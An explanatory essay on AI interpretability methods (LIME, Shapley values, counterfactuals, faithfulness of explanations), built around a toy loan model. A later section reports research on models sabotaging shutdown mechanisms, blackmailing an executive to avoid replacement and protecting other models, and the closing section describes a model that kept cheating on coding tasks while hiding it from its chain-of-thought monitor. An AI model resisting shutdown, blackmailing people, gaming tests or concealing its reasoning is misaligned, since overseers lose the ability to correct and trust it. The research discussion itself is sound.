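# Mechanistic and behavioural interpretability as tools for understanding and correcting AI decisions

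## What it means to explain a network's decision

Interpretability is the effort to find out what artificial neural networks learn and why they produce their outputs. A neural network is a program that computes an output from an input using a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a body of examples. Hospitals, banks and software companies use such networks to read scans, score loan applications and carry out tasks on computers. A network's decision is its output on a particular input, whether a label, an answer or an action. People affected by a decision often want to know the reason for it, and want someone to correct it if the reason is bad.

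Researchers look for the reasons behind a network's decision by varying the input and watching the output, by reading what a language model writes about its own reasoning, by tracing the computation inside the network, and by translating its internal activity into words. Their vocabulary is unsettled. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word "interpretability" for several different ideas and rarely defined it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, noted that there were still no universally accepted definitions.

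### From an application form to a refusal

An invented loan model, far smaller than any real one, is enough to show the parts. It takes three numbers from an application: the debt ratio d, meaning the share of the applicant's available credit already in use; the number p of late payments in the past year; and a number z, which is 1 if the address lies in a district where earlier borrowers often defaulted and 0 if it does not. The model then computes:

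- h₁ = max(0, 2d + p − 3)
- h₂ = max(0, 3z + 0.5p − 1)
- score = h₁ + h₂, with a refusal if the score is above 1

The fixed numbers in these formulas (2, −3, 0.5 and so on) are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every applicant. The values h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network computes separately for each input. Units that the network computes in the same step form a layer. The "max" turns negative sums into zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

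Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio of 0.45, one late payment and an address in the marked district. The first sum is 0.9 + 1 − 3 = −1.1, so h₁ is 0. The second is 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. The score is 2.5, and the model refuses her.

A language model works on text, which it first cuts into tokens: words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers. In the transformer, the dominant design, every layer adds something to that list, as Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). An attention module mostly moves information from one token's position to another, and a second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position. Leaving out a rescaling step, the activations h after layer ℓ are

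h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

so the last layer holds a running total of everything that earlier parts have written. From that total the model scores every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. A language model that handles loan applications may therefore spread its refusal over many tokens, which makes the decision harder to trace than a single score.

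### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

Engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but the training itself sets the weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it this way: "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." Anyone with full access to the model can still read every weight and activation, which no one can do with a brain, and can print all the arithmetic behind any decision.

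Such a printout explains little, most obviously because it is so large. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. He separates this from decomposability, where each input, weight and step has a plain meaning of its own, and from algorithmic transparency, where the training procedure is well understood, for instance because it provably converges to a unique solution. The loan model is simulatable and decomposable, but a network with billions of weights is neither. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can also be too large for a person to step through.

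Relevance matters as much as size. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that an explanation keeps only the causes that made a difference to whether the event occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a breaking window. Physics can describe in great detail how the glass shattered, but most of that detail has no bearing on whether it shattered. In the loan calculation, we can drop h₁, because it contributes nothing, and the late payment, because without it the score would be 2.0 and the model would still refuse. That leaves the district. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes the related point that good explanations compress the observations by exploiting regularities in them.

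*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews findings from philosophy and psychology about the explanations people give each other. It distinguishes causal attribution, which is extracting a chain of causes and displaying it, from explanation, which also requires selecting the one or two causes that answer the other person's question.

### Why this decision and not another

On Miller's account, someone who asks why P happened is nearly always asking why P happened rather than Q, even if they don't mention Q. P is the fact, and Q, the outcome they expected, is the foil. Miller's example is the question of why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but it is useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

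The refused applicant could have several foils in mind. She may ask why the model refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her and approved a colleague with the same debts, or why it refuses her now when it approved her last year. If the colleague's form differs only in the address, the applicant's district is a complete answer to the second question, and the explanation need not mention debts. Contrasts are practical because the explainer has to find only what differs between the two cases, but software often has to guess the foil. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold, however, that some why-questions have no foil and call for an unbroken causal chain. They associate such questions with curiosity and contrastive ones with surprise, and a refused applicant is more likely to be surprised than curious.

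A contrast specifies the question, and a causal answer must identify something that would have changed the outcome. In James Woodward's interventionist theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C is a cause of E if some intervention on C would change E. An intervention is a clean experimental change that affects E only through C. An explanation then needs a general relation E = f(C), the actual value of C, and the ability to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions about what E would have been for other values of C. A man's taking birth control pills does not explain why he is not pregnant, since stopping the pills would change nothing. What-if questions are easy to ask about the loan model.

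| Application | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Refuse |
| Debt ratio cut from 0.45 to 0.10 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Refuse |
| No late payment | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Refuse |
| Address in another district | 0 | 0 | 0 | Approve |

Critics of Woodward, among them Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, object that his test always favours the most detailed explanation, because finer detail can be used to answer more what-if questions. By that test, the best explanation of a neural network's output would be the full list of its weights, which can be used to answer every what-if question about that output. For the applicant, however, the full list is not the best explanation, because her foil limits her question to one difference and most of the information in the weights is irrelevant to it. An engineer who has to repair the model may well need that detail.

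Explanations also differ in how many decisions they cover. Suppose a second applicant also has a debt ratio of 0.45, but has three late payments and an address outside the marked district. His activations are 0.9 and 0.5, his score is 1.4, and the model refuses him. With a debt ratio of 0.10, his score would be 0.7 and he would get the loan. His debt therefore decided the outcome, although debt played no part in the decision about the first applicant. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, call an explanation local if it covers a single input or its close neighbourhood, and global if it covers the model's reasoning over all its data. "This model penalises heavy borrowing" is a fair global statement about the loan model but a false local one about the first applicant. Barez and colleagues draw the same distinction in research on network internals,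 between work that looks for the components behind a whole capability, such as comparing numbers, and work that follows a single query to its answer.

### Behavioural and mechanistic interpretability

A researcher can change the address on the form and record the new decision without seeing inside the model. Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through input-output pairs (x, f(x)), with x drawn from a finite test set and the model treated as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability examines how the model's internal computations, meaning its activations and the weights that produce them, relate to its behaviour. A mechanistic researcher would read off h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2.5, then set h₂ to zero for this applicant and see the score fall to 0. Removing a part of the model in this way is called ablation.

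The main weakness of the behavioural approach is that the test set is finite. Two models can agree on every tested input yet compute their answers differently, one by a sound rule and the other by a shortcut that later fails. If the lender tests the loan model only on people with at most one late payment and a debt ratio no higher than 1, h₁ is zero for all of them, so the tests cannot distinguish this model from one that lacks h₁ and ignores debt altogether. The difference would appear in the models' outputs when someone like the second applicant applied, but inspecting the weights would have revealed it immediately.

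A single unit in a large network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something a human can name. Finding a feature is not enough to explain a decision because, as Lyu and colleagues stress, a network does not necessarily use the information it encodes. For example, a loan model's activations might carry a trace of the applicant's sex that has no effect on the score. For this reason, Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for analyses that intervene on the internals and establish cause and effect. They also concede that such analyses are often incomplete and become resource-intensive on large models.

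*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the opposition between mechanistic and behavioural interpretability misleading at best. Mechanistic researchers use behaviour to identify what needs explaining, and they measure it again after ablating part of a network. The objection describes good practice accurately, but the definitions remain useful because they specify what evidence an explanation rests on.

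### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the lender drafts two letters to the first applicant explaining why it refused her. One gives her address as the reason, saying that earlier borrowers in her district often defaulted and that the same application from elsewhere would have succeeded. Neither side would welcome this explanation, since she has not defaulted and cannot easily move, and the lender knows that districts can stand in for race. The other letter gives her debts as the reason, saying that she is using 45 per cent of her available credit. The table shows that this second explanation is false, although it sounds like prudent banking.

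In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The address letter is faithful, while the debt letter is only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because legal consequences depend on it. Lyu and colleagues report that, in credit scoring, researchers have shown that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

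Both letters are post-hoc explanations, meaning they were produced after the fact for a model that was not built to be readable. Such an explanation may or may not be faithful, and one that is plausible but unfaithful is a rationalisation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers models that are readable by design, though Jacovi and Goldberg caution that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs to be verified.

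*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give a wrong answer along with a faithful explanation of how it reached that answer. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The explanation "low risk, because the patient has asthma" would be faithful to that model, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide whom to treat first.

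Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems faithful does not help, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers instead rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

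Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so on some inputs the two will differ. Anyone who looks for a counter-example will find one, so every method would fail a yes-or-no test. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A tool that always named the debt ratio would be wrong about the first loan applicant and right about the second. Knowing which applicants it is right about would be more useful than knowing only that it is unfaithful.

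Even a faithful explanation can mislead a reader who misinterprets it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied systems in which one component highlights words in a text and another decides from those words alone, so the highlights show all the evidence the second component receives. A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted will assume that the word's meaning affected the decision. But the first component could also reach a verdict itself and pass it on through the pattern of highlighting. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on this pattern, with the words removed. On film reviews, where guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, the classifier predicted one system's decisions 69 per cent of the time and another's 54 per cent. The systems' design allowed the verdict to be passed on this way, though these results do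 not prove that it was.

### What each use demands

People want explanations so they can understand a model, decide how far to trust it, and correct it. Lipton shows that an explanation can serve one of these aims without serving the others.

A limited understanding of a model can be enough. A diagnostic model that points to similar past cases may inform a doctor without revealing anything about its inner workings. Someone who wants to learn about the world from the model needs to understand more, because a network trained to predict learns associations, and the asthma case shows how misleading an association can be as evidence of a cause.

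Lipton asks what it means to trust a model. If trust means confidence that the model performs well, accuracy figures are enough and explanations add nothing. He suggests that it also matters which cases the model gets right. If it errs only where people also err, handing over control makes the decisions no worse, but errors on cases that people get right are a reason to keep a human in charge. An explanation helps here if it lets a person tell the model's good decisions from its bad ones, even if it is not faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool, but it would not help anyone dispute a decision, because every highlight misstates the model's reasons.

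Correcting a decision demands the most from an explanation. Lipton, discussing European rules under which people could contest automated decisions, concluded that a useful explanation must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and must come with a way to change the decision if those claims are false. The address letter meets the first condition, because the applicant can check which district she lives in and a regulator can resubmit her form with another address. If she follows the debt letter, she will pay down her balance, reapply and be refused again. However, faithful explanations also show people how to get round a rule. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which does not improve their ability to repay.

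Barez and colleagues warn that locating a mechanism and causally confirming it does not automatically give researchers reliable control over the behaviour. In the loan model, if an engineer deletes h₂ to stop the model from penalising the district, the first applicant gets her loan. But the second applicant is approved too, because h₂ also contributed part of the penalty for late payments, and without it his score falls from 1.4 to 0.9. Setting only the district's weight to zero would have approved her and still refused him.

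## Explaining from inputs and outputs

The loan form has only three entries, so anyone can test the model by changing one and resubmitting the form. But a photograph has thousands of pixels and a news report may have hundreds of words, and the effect of changing one pixel or word may depend on the others. Researchers have therefore devised procedures that try many variants of an input and condense the results into a short explanation. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations are among the best known.

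### LIME: a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input, where a short weighted sum can stand in for it. To find that sum, the software goes through these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
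2. Make thousands of variants by switching off random parts, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K parts to these results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of input x is the g that minimises

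L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the model and g a candidate sum. L is the squared difference between f and g, added up over the variants. Each variant z counts in proportion to πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The term Ω(g) rules out sums with more than K parts.

For the first loan applicant, let "switching off" mean a debt ratio of 0.10, no late payments and an address outside the marked district. The three entries then have eight variants. The score is 2.5 with both the address and the late payment switched on, 2.0 with the address but no late payment, and 0 without the address. If all eight variants count equally, the best fit is

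score ≈ −0.125 + 2.25 × address + 0.25 × late payment + 0 × debt.

The fit correctly gives the address by far the most weight and debt none. For her actual application, however, it yields 2.375 instead of 2.5. Among these variants, a late payment matters only if the address is in the marked district, and a weighted sum cannot express that. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. The choice of parts can also hide the reason for a decision. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no list of image patches will reveal that reason.

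Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME against known answers by training product-review classifiers that used at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. They also applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3 per cent.

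The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used a classifier deliberately trained badly on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Its predictions were shown to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of them trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the image patches LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students saw only this faulty classifier, so the experiment does not show whether they would have kept trusting a sound one.

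LIME draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Larger samples reduce this variation but take longer. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes.

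### Shapley values: sharing out the output

The weights and the neighbourhood in LIME are matters of judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) looked instead for a method that followed from stated requirements. They used the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each adds on average. In their version, SHAP, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output.

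Suppose a lender's model gives an approval probability of 0.30 when neither the applicant's income nor her debt is known. In practice this means averaging the model's output over many applicants. With her income alone the probability is 0.50, with her low debt alone it is 0.40, and with both it is 0.80. If income comes first, it adds 0.20, and low debt then adds 0.30. If low debt comes first, it adds 0.10, and income then adds 0.40. Averaged over the two orders, income adds 0.30 and low debt adds 0.20, which together account for the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

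For a set F of inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Seven inputs have 128 subsets and 20 have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

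Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing input must have a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other inputs are present. The LIME fit for the loan applicant breaks the first condition because it gives 2.375 instead of 2.5. With the same stand-in values, the Shapley values are 2.25 for the address, 0.25 for the late payment and 0 for debt, which add up to 2.5.

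The numbers can be hard to interpret even though they are unique. Model A in the table is the one from the example above, and model B is also invented.

| Known facts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Low debt only | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value of income | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value of low debt | 0.20 | 0.20 |

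Income always adds 0.30 in model B, but in model A it adds 0.20 by itself and 0.40 when the applicant also has low debt. The Shapley values are the same for both models because the method splits the extra effect of having both equally between income and debt. An applicant who sees only "income: 0.30" cannot tell which model assessed her application.

The number compares the output we should expect with and without knowing her income, so it also doesn't predict what would happen if her income changed. Approval might already have levelled off at her income, so earning more would add nothing. Correlated inputs cause another problem. Suppose a model ignores postcodes, but people in some postcodes earn more. Learning the postcode then changes the output we should expect, so the postcode can receive credit although the model never uses it. Software often avoids this by treating the inputs as independent,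 but it then has to run the model on combinations that may not occur among real applicants.

### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that flips the decision

A refused applicant may find it more useful to be told what would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused on an income of £30,000 but would have been offered the loan on £45,000. The paper proposes such explanations partly as a way to explain automated decisions under European data protection law.

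Finding a counterfactual is like training in reverse. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the software keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is the gap between the model's output on x′ and the desired output y′. The second is the distance between x′ and the original x. The software solves for x′, raises λ to give the first term more weight, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, and each is a possible explanation.

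The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies across the data. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if people differ a lot in that respect. Adding up absolute differences, as opposed to squares, tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

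The second loan applicant, with a debt ratio of 0.45 and three late payments, could get his loan either by cutting the ratio to 0.25 or by having one fewer late payment. If the MAD is 0.10 for debt ratios and 1 for late payments, these changes have distances of 2 and 1, and the software reports the late payment. If debt ratios vary more, with a MAD of 0.25, the distances are 0.8 and 1, and the software reports the debt ratio instead, although the model is the same. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account what each person can change when choosing them.

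They tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score, and looked for changes that would lead to an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the method produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which are impossible. With the recommended distance, the exam scores of the five students shown changed but their grade averages did not. Race also changed for the two Black students. One of them would have received an average prediction if he or she had been white and had scored 33.5 on the exam.

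That result is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for the three white students did not change race. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that an attribute's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that it was irrelevant. A counterfactual shows one way to change the decision and omits the other dependencies.

### When the methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

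The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs. They did not think the raw numbers from different methods were comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures of agreement and compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes very slightly.

On a network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. LIME and SHAP, which both scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while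 the correlation between two gradient methods that scored single pixels was 0.001. Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the explanations to settle.

Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For example, the first loan applicant's late payment has a gradient of 0.5, since a small increase in it would raise her score by half as much. Its Shapley value is 0.25, and it is not part of the counterfactual, because removing it would not get her the loan. All three results are correct, but a user who treats them as measurements of a single quantity called "importance" will think they contradict each other.

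Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 academics and practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In about a third of cases, participants chose based on the theory behind a method or how recent it was. In another third, they chose the explanation that better fitted their intuition, which amounts to choosing by plausibility. The study's headline figure, that 86 per cent resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to, comes from only the 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Two of the 14 said they would try to measure fidelity.

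*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it, with an adjustable limit on how much they disagree. Users would no longer have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can both mislead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some instability is unavoidable when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose a loan application includes both monthly and annual income. Equally accurate models may rely on either. If a ranking of inputs by importance is faithful to each model, it will change when the lender retrains. A ranking that never changes will be wrong about some of the models, and one that leaves the two inputs unordered is incomplete. The proof assumes only that such equally accurate models exist, and it has been verified with the proof checker Lean.

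### A limit on what attributions reveal

Someone who sees that income has a positive attribution will probably conclude that more income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than a guess. It cites a study of cancer trials whose investigators made the same mistake when they took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

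Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

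A model with income as its only input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the approval probability is 0.80 at the applicant's income and 0.50 on average. Completeness then fixes the attribution of income at 0.30, whether the probability curve is rising, flat or falling at her income. The curve can have any slope there, as long as the rest of it keeps the average at 0.50. Income can therefore have the same attribution in two models that respond to a pay rise in opposite ways.

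The proof needs two assumptions. Inputs must be able to vary continuously around the case in question, with some of the baseline lying outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to include the bent curves, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Now suppose a user applies some test to the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour, for example that more income helps or that it hurts. The test's specificity is the chance that it keeps the first hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is the chance that it rejects the first when the second is true, both taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

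specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality.

A worst case over all possible models could understate how well explanation methods work on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images.

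The result does not apply in several cases. If the model is linear, attributions recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change to an input. A user with a definite question can also answer it by running the model on many changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would show, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent sensitivity, whether a 5 per cent change in ten watermark pixels can move an output by more than 1 per cent. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together. The result also does not apply to counterfactual explanations, because each one reports an actual run of the model that anyone with access can repeat.

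### Changing the prompt: why did models resist shutdown?

The direct approach with a language model is to change the prompt. The experimenter alters one sentence, keeps the rest, and compares how often the model behaves in a certain way with each version. Frequencies are needed because the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers used this method in a dispute over whether AI models try to preserve themselves.

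Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* describes increasingly firm instructions that Palisade gave the models. In one, Palisade asked the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished. In the firmest, Palisade told the model that it must do so, and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted.

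The behaviour could come from a drive to survive, or from a conflict between two instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, when it was unclear to the model which mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, tried to separate these explanations. They began by reading what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it reasoned. The model often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle and raised the possibility that getting round it was the real test. They compare the model to a player in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game.

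Written reasoning can be inaccurate, so the researchers used it to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing the prompt. One variant stated explicitly that complying with shutdown took priority over the task, and Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, stopped resisting. Another variant removed the conflict by asking the models to shut down only after finishing the task, and they complied every time. The second result is harder to reconcile with a strong survival drive, because a model that wanted to keep running would still have had a reason to resist.

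Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued that this environment has too many confounding factors to provide compelling evidence of self-preservation, though they did not rule it out. If the models had any preference for staying on, their preference for following the user's instructions strongly overrode it. The researchers did not present clearer instructions as a general remedy, since nobody can anticipate every unwanted action.

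One critic, in the discussion published with the study, objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable model with a task has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. On this view, the clarified prompt showed only that the instruction outweighed this reasoning. The DeepMind side accepted that the models reasoned this way about the task in front of them, but distinguished this from having a goal that persists across situations. The two sides disagreed about how much that distinction matters. If developers can reliably set goals and overriding limits in plain language, shutdown resistance that arises from the immediate task is manageable. The critic thought that prompts could block individual behaviours such as this one, but that there are too many such behaviours for this to work in the long term.

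In *Help Keep AI Under Human Control*, Palisade Research also emphasises the task, writing that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. But it disputes how much clear instructions achieve. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models subverted the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's messages. Ambiguity alone does not easily explain this, because models are generally supposed to give the system prompt more authority. However, the models differed substantially, and their behaviour was sensitive to wording.

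The two groups' results are compatible if the effect of an instruction depends on the model and the exact prompt. That makes it risky to generalise from a few prompts, whatever the results. If changing the wording stops the behaviour, then wording matters in that setting, but the behaviour may return under an untried wording.

Results in other settings have been harder to explain. A commenter on the DeepMind study pointed to experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which most models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement, even when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have had the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested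 two explanations, both of which fit the behaviour. The models might be imitating human loyalty, or they might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

### What outputs cannot settle

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants to be able to determine whether a model that took a harmful action was "scheming" or just "confused", because the two call for different responses. The team describes the shutdown study as a first attempt on an easier problem. The models in that study misbehaved often, so the researchers could compare rates across prompts. They would have far less to compare if a model misbehaved rarely and avoided detection. Barez and colleagues also warn that behavioural safety measures are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. Until the model acts on those aims, its outputs may look the same as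 those of a well-behaved model.

More tests can narrow the gap, but even a complete record of a model's outputs would not reveal how the model computes them. The loan model's score is max(0, a) + max(0, b), where a is its sum for debt and late payments and b is its sum for the district and late payments. A second model could compute a, b and a + b, then take the largest of these three numbers and zero. The two models give the same score for every possible application, so LIME, SHAP and every counterfactual search cannot distinguish them.

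The difference doesn't matter to an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, but it does matter to an engineer who has to remove the district penalty. In the original model, the engineer only has to set one weight to zero. In the second model, that weight appears in the formulas for both b and a + b. If the engineer sets it to zero only in the formula for b, a + b is still 1.4 for the first applicant, and the model still refuses her.

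## The model's own account of its reasons

Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why Gemini resisted shutdown by first reading the reasoning it had written, then changing the prompt. Language models can give reasons in words, which the loan model cannot do. These explanations are easy to read and concern the decision at issue. But the network that made the decision also wrote the explanation, so a reader needs some way to tell whether it is true.

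### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the chain can influence the answer. Companies now train "reasoning models" to write long chains.

An explanation that the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. It can still be accurate, because the attention modules can draw on activations that the model computed while producing the answer. But the model can also write a convincing explanation using only the question, the answer and general knowledge of how people justify such answers, as could an outsider with no access to the model.

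In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) call both kinds of account self-explanations. The term also covers other forms, such as a counterfactual in which the model states that it would have rated a film review as positive if the word "boring" had been "great". Anyone can check that claim by running the model on the changed review. A chain of thought rarely contains such a definite prediction, so researchers have devised other tests for it.

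### What training rewards

A language model first learns to predict human-written text, which includes many explanations. Developers then use human ratings to make its answers more helpful, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that this favours explanations that people find coherent. Raters cannot see what caused an answer, so if they had to rate the two letters to the refused loan applicant, they might well prefer the false one about her debts. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which typically rewards chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. This makes the chain useful for reaching the answer, but it does not reward the model for mentioning everything that influenced that answer.

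Grading a model's chain of thought can make it a less reliable guide to the model's reasons. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer wrote about it openly.

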